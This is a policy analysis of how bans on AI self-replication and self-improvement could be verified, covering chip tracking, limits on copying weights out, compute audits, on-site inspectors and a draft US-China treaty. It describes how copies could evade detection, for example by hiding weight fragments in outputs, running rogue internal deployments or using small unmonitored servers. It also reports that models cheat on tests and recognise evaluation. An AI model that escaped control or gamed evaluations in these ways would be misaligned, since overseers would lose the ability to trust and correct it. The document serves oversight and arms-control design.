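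The strongest prohibition that seems justified now is a narrow ban on letting an AI system put its own successor to work without a human decision. Companies would have to change little today because, as far as anyone has reported, people still decide which new models to adopt. Compliance would become harder as companies automated more of their research, so legislators will probably find the ban easier to pass in 2027 than later. A full moratorium would be reasonable if a closed loop of AI self-improvement is only months away and most of the leading developers can be made to stop. If the loop is further off, or the rules would cover only a few companies, supervision and a speed limit would preserve more useful research and lose less protection.

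## How compliance could be checked

Enforcing rules against self-replication and recursive self-improvement requires looking for different things, because recursive self-improvement uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, while self-replication may take minutes and need only one server.

### What a training run and a copy leave behind

Analysts often measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk, takes about 290,000 chip-days.

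Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. The table combines their findings with the speed given above, assuming each chip draws about one kilowatt.

| Chips | Time for a run of 10²⁵ operations | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size |
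| 1,000 | 9½ months | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 8 years | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | 99 years | 8 kilowatts | Nothing |

The evidence for the 10,000-chip line is fairly thin because it comes from one open study. In that study, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

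The bottom row shows roughly what one copy needs. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold a model with about 600 billion weights at one byte each, and it draws as much power as a few kitchen ovens. Satellites can't detect a server that small, so enforcing a rule on copying depends mainly on keeping the weights from getting out.

Locating a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A company with a million chips could finish the 10²⁵ run in about seven hours, or in a month using 1% of them. For companies that run such data centres openly, the useful checks are those made inside the building.

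### Keeping the weights in

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that other software reach a model only through a narrow interface, and that developers monitor this interface for signs that the weights are being copied out. An inspector could test these defences by asking staff to try to move out a dummy file as large as the weights.

Developers can also limit outbound traffic. At one megabit a second, a file of 1,000 gigabytes would take about three months to send, which gives a security team time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. The paper also suggests letting the server send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so that a model could not start a transfer by itself.

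A popular service can't restrict its traffic so tightly. If it produces a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, its answers add up to 1,000 gigabytes in roughly three days, and someone could hide pieces of the weights in them. The Google DeepMind researchers also cite work showing that an attacker without the file can work out approximate weights or details of a model's design by sending enough queries.

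These defences also miss copies that never leave the company, such as the small rogue deployments that METR considers possible. To find such copies, the company would have to compare its list of approved instances with the chips in use.

Cloud companies can check who is renting their machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks these checks are technically straightforward for a single provider, but a customer can split its work among several. One proposal would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total approaches a legal threshold. That could catch a large training run but not a copy of a model, because a copy running on thirteen chips uses about 2,200 chip-hours in a week, or 0.03% of the 6.9 million in the 10²⁵-operation training run. Checks for copying would therefore have to cover nearly everyone who rents a suitable server.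 They might still be worthwhile, since every model tested in RepliBench failed the simulated identity check, but they would not stop an agent that uses a stolen account or breaks into someone else's machine.

Incident reports help only after somebody has noticed a copy. A useful report would give the network addresses the copy had contacted and a digital fingerprint of its weights file, so that cloud companies could search for it. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the companies would also have to look for files of similar size and structure.

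Once a developer publishes the weights, guarding them and limiting traffic no longer help. Identity checks still make renting servers harder, but a cloud company can't easily tell an unauthorised copy from the many lawful ones. Incident reports still help owners clean their machines, though the developer can't recall the model. Inspectors would instead have to check that whoever operates the agents keeps a record of each copy and can stop it, which is feasible with a registered company but not with an anonymous criminal.

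### Why a meter can't recognise research

Chips do the same kind of work whether a customer asks a model to repair a web page or the company's own agent asks it to repair a training program. Power use and network traffic may be nearly identical, so no one could tell from a meter which request helped to build the next model.

Training is easier to recognise because the chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort work by its pattern of activity, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95% accuracy leaves many false alarms. If a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day and 100 of them are training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly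 flag 495 other jobs.

Modern training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Much of it consists of a model attempting practice tasks, which looks like ordinary use until the company adjusts the weights. A customer's conversation can also become training material later. An auditor therefore needs to know who asked for the work and what happened to the output.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

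*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all the compute they use. Each entry would record the chips, the time and the user. For research, it would also include the code and data. For customer service, it would include the model, whether the output feeds into training, and the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

The company would then sort the entries and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research. 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company trains on.

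Dean and Larsen count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research. This rule is strict, but a looser one would let a company relabel its most useful experiments as safety work. In August 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, proposed that companies move compute out of dangerous automated research once it passes a threshold and into other uses, such as customer service. Nobody could verify such a move without accounts that sort compute by the type of work it supports.

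A company could hide a training run by reporting chips as idle while they were in use. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it falsely reported 7% of them as idle, it could hide a whole 10²⁵-operation training run in six weeks. An auditor would need to compare the log with the electricity meter, because a chip that is switched off uses no power.

Misclassified research is harder to find. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe perhaps thirty of a company's non-capability projects, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If 1% of that compute were actually capability research, a single report would have about a 26% chance of including some of it. Over a year of fortnightly reports, the chance would be almost 100%, but readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

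They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic scheme, and estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size still matters under a tight limit. If a company could spend 20% of its compute on capability research and hid another 6% of the total, it would do 30% more research than the rule allowed. They worry most about research on other companies' chips and misclassified work, either of which can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They would put the reports in financial disclosures as soon as possible, so that executives would be liable for errors.

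The same logs could show who approved each run. Each research entry would identify the agent that started the job and any further jobs or agents that it started. An auditor could follow these links back from a new model, and if they did not lead to a person, nobody had approved the run. To check a deployment lag, the auditor could search for research jobs that used a model before its waiting period ended. Neither check would show whether the person who approved a run understood it.

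### Evaluators and inspectors inside companies

Compute figures can stay the same while control passes from people to agents. Lifland and colleagues list staff surveys among the reports that SB 27 would require, and these might detect the shift if they asked about specific events. "When did you last reject a model's proposal?" is a better question than "How much faster do you work?", because people are poor at estimating their own speed. Managers could still pressure staff, so someone outside the company should collect the answers.

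Outside evaluators often have too little time and access to check such answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release, and may have to share one connection with a strict usage limit. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, pointed out in May that even the limited access evaluators get has been voluntary.

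An embedded evaluator could watch how a company uses a model between releases, when much of the automated research happens. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a modest precedent, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a model might start a rogue deployment.

On-site inspectors could pick a model that the company had recently adopted, ask for the approval record, and question the person who signed it. They could also count chips and read the power meters. Brakel notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors in September 2026. Inspectors would learn more if they could arrive unannounced and talk to staff without a manager present.

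### Checking a rival state

A government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, but the United States and China would each have to believe that the other was doing so and was not running a secret project.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: stopping people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A registry could record each chip from the factory to the data centre.

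Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale use of chips:

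- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology. The first three could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

Whistleblowers would be less useful against automated research than against older secret projects. If fifty people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If agents do most of the work and only five people know, that chance falls to about 10%. Agents leave transcripts, but inspectors can read them only if the company has kept them and hands them over.

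Arms control is an imperfect precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, and argues that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. That is true of a model's behaviour, but inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, so they can verify a limit on compute much more easily than a promise that a model is safe.

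Researchers in the United States and China have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western scholars (2026) discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will require more testing and contact with the authorities.

### A draft treaty

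The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has written the most detailed proposal for such checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades.

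| Subject | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations; between 10²² and 10²⁴, approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Older models | A ban on further training above 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site within 120 days; an updated register every 90 days |
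| Transfers | Fourteen days' notice and approval before any chips move |
| Use | Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeats of declared work; chips switched off if these are not enough |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, up to 20 times a year in each country |

The 16-chip limit follows from a calculation like the one for the 10²⁵ run. Scher and colleagues assume a lower-precision number format and higher chip utilization, which make each chip about two and a half times as fast as assumed above. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Small unmonitored clusters could do modest training, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

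The limit would not stop a working copy from running on an unmonitored cluster, because even a model with a trillion weights needs only about thirteen chips. The draft also lets people keep using published models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them.

Limiting chips alone would not stop progress, because better methods get more from the same hardware. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

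American and Chinese officials would check the research limits by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would accept only methods on an approved list for training above 10²² operations, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make monitoring them plausible. They admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

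Automated research creates a larger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues write that verifying whether anyone is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They accepted this weakness because, in August 2025, models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field substantially by themselves. A year later, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, an agreement made now would also need to monitor how people use existing models, which requires more invasive checks.

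The inspection procedure has another gap. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still gather evidence through its intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements. That would discourage vetoes, but inspectors would still have no access to a site if a country vetoed the inspection.

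### Which methods exist now

| Method | Present state | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers | Usable now, given access | Only the time to recruit and train people |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | None |
| Recognising training by its activity | Works with cooperative users | Engineering but no fundamental research, according to Ansari |
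| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | No firm estimate |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | In development | Under two years to design and test, then time to install |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more for wide use |

The estimate for added processors comes from an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Each processor would sit beside an AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the work the owner had declared.

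Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder large training runs, because training moves far more data than conversation does. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else. Text passes through the slow link easily, but a single round of adjustments to a model's weights can be as large as the weights file itself, and training needs many rounds. The slow link would barely affect research agents, which need to send only text.

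In one design for a built-in meter, thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the owner needs a new licence to continue. Ansari calculates that the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. SB 27 would let developers choose a flattering way to measure their compute. A tamper-resistant count would prevent this, but it would not show what the computation was for.

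Other equipment is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that both sides could trust to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Checking a rival's declared work by repeating it would need a data centre that both sides consider secure, and nobody has built one.

Scher and colleagues expect chip security good enough to resist capable states that cheat in secret to take two to five years to develop. They think adding it to existing chips could take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between 2030 and 2034. If AI matches the best human researchers during 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, any agreement made in time would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

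### Secrecy, cost and surveillance

Companies and governments will worry that inspectors are spies. The worry is reasonable, because anyone who can reach the weights can leak them, and a careless inspection system could cause the uncontrolled copying it was meant to prevent. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data for a monitored training run, but the inspectors could not take storage devices away. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Evaluators should normally see logs and test results, and work with the weights only on the developer's own machines.

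The cost of inspections depends mostly on the minimum size of the sites they cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Stationing two permanent inspectors at each of 1,325 sites would cost about $800 million a year, assuming $300,000 per inspector. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 25,000 H100s, a small fraction of what the industry owns. But there may be 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, and the same staffing would cost $18 billion a year. This is a good reason to move chips into fewer sites, as the MIRI draft requires. Switching off chips that inspectors can't verify could cost far more than the inspections.

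Surveillance is a more serious objection. Under the MIRI draft, governments would track researchers' jobs and interview them about their work, powers that an authoritarian government could easily misuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would be worse. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly close will find this convincing, whereas the surveillance would begin at once. Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by watching only very large uses of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A rule on copying needs much less intrusion, since nobody has to monitor what researchers are thinking about.

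### When fewer chips are enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A month-long run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Satellites would probably miss the 1,100-chip run, and 120 chips would almost fit in a single container. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design most current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

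Scher and colleagues reply that research limits would slow this decline. They may be right, but the chip limits, which are the easiest part of the agreement to check, would then depend on the research limits, which are the hardest. If secret research continued, the chip limits would gradually fail, and governments might not find out until someone had trained a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues would lower the limits as methods improved, but they accept that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

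A shorter agreement would require less of inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development while their compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, which is 18.9 months in one worked example. The figure depends on the model's assumptions. Governments could lengthen the period by limiting chip production during the pause, as the MIRI draft would allow.
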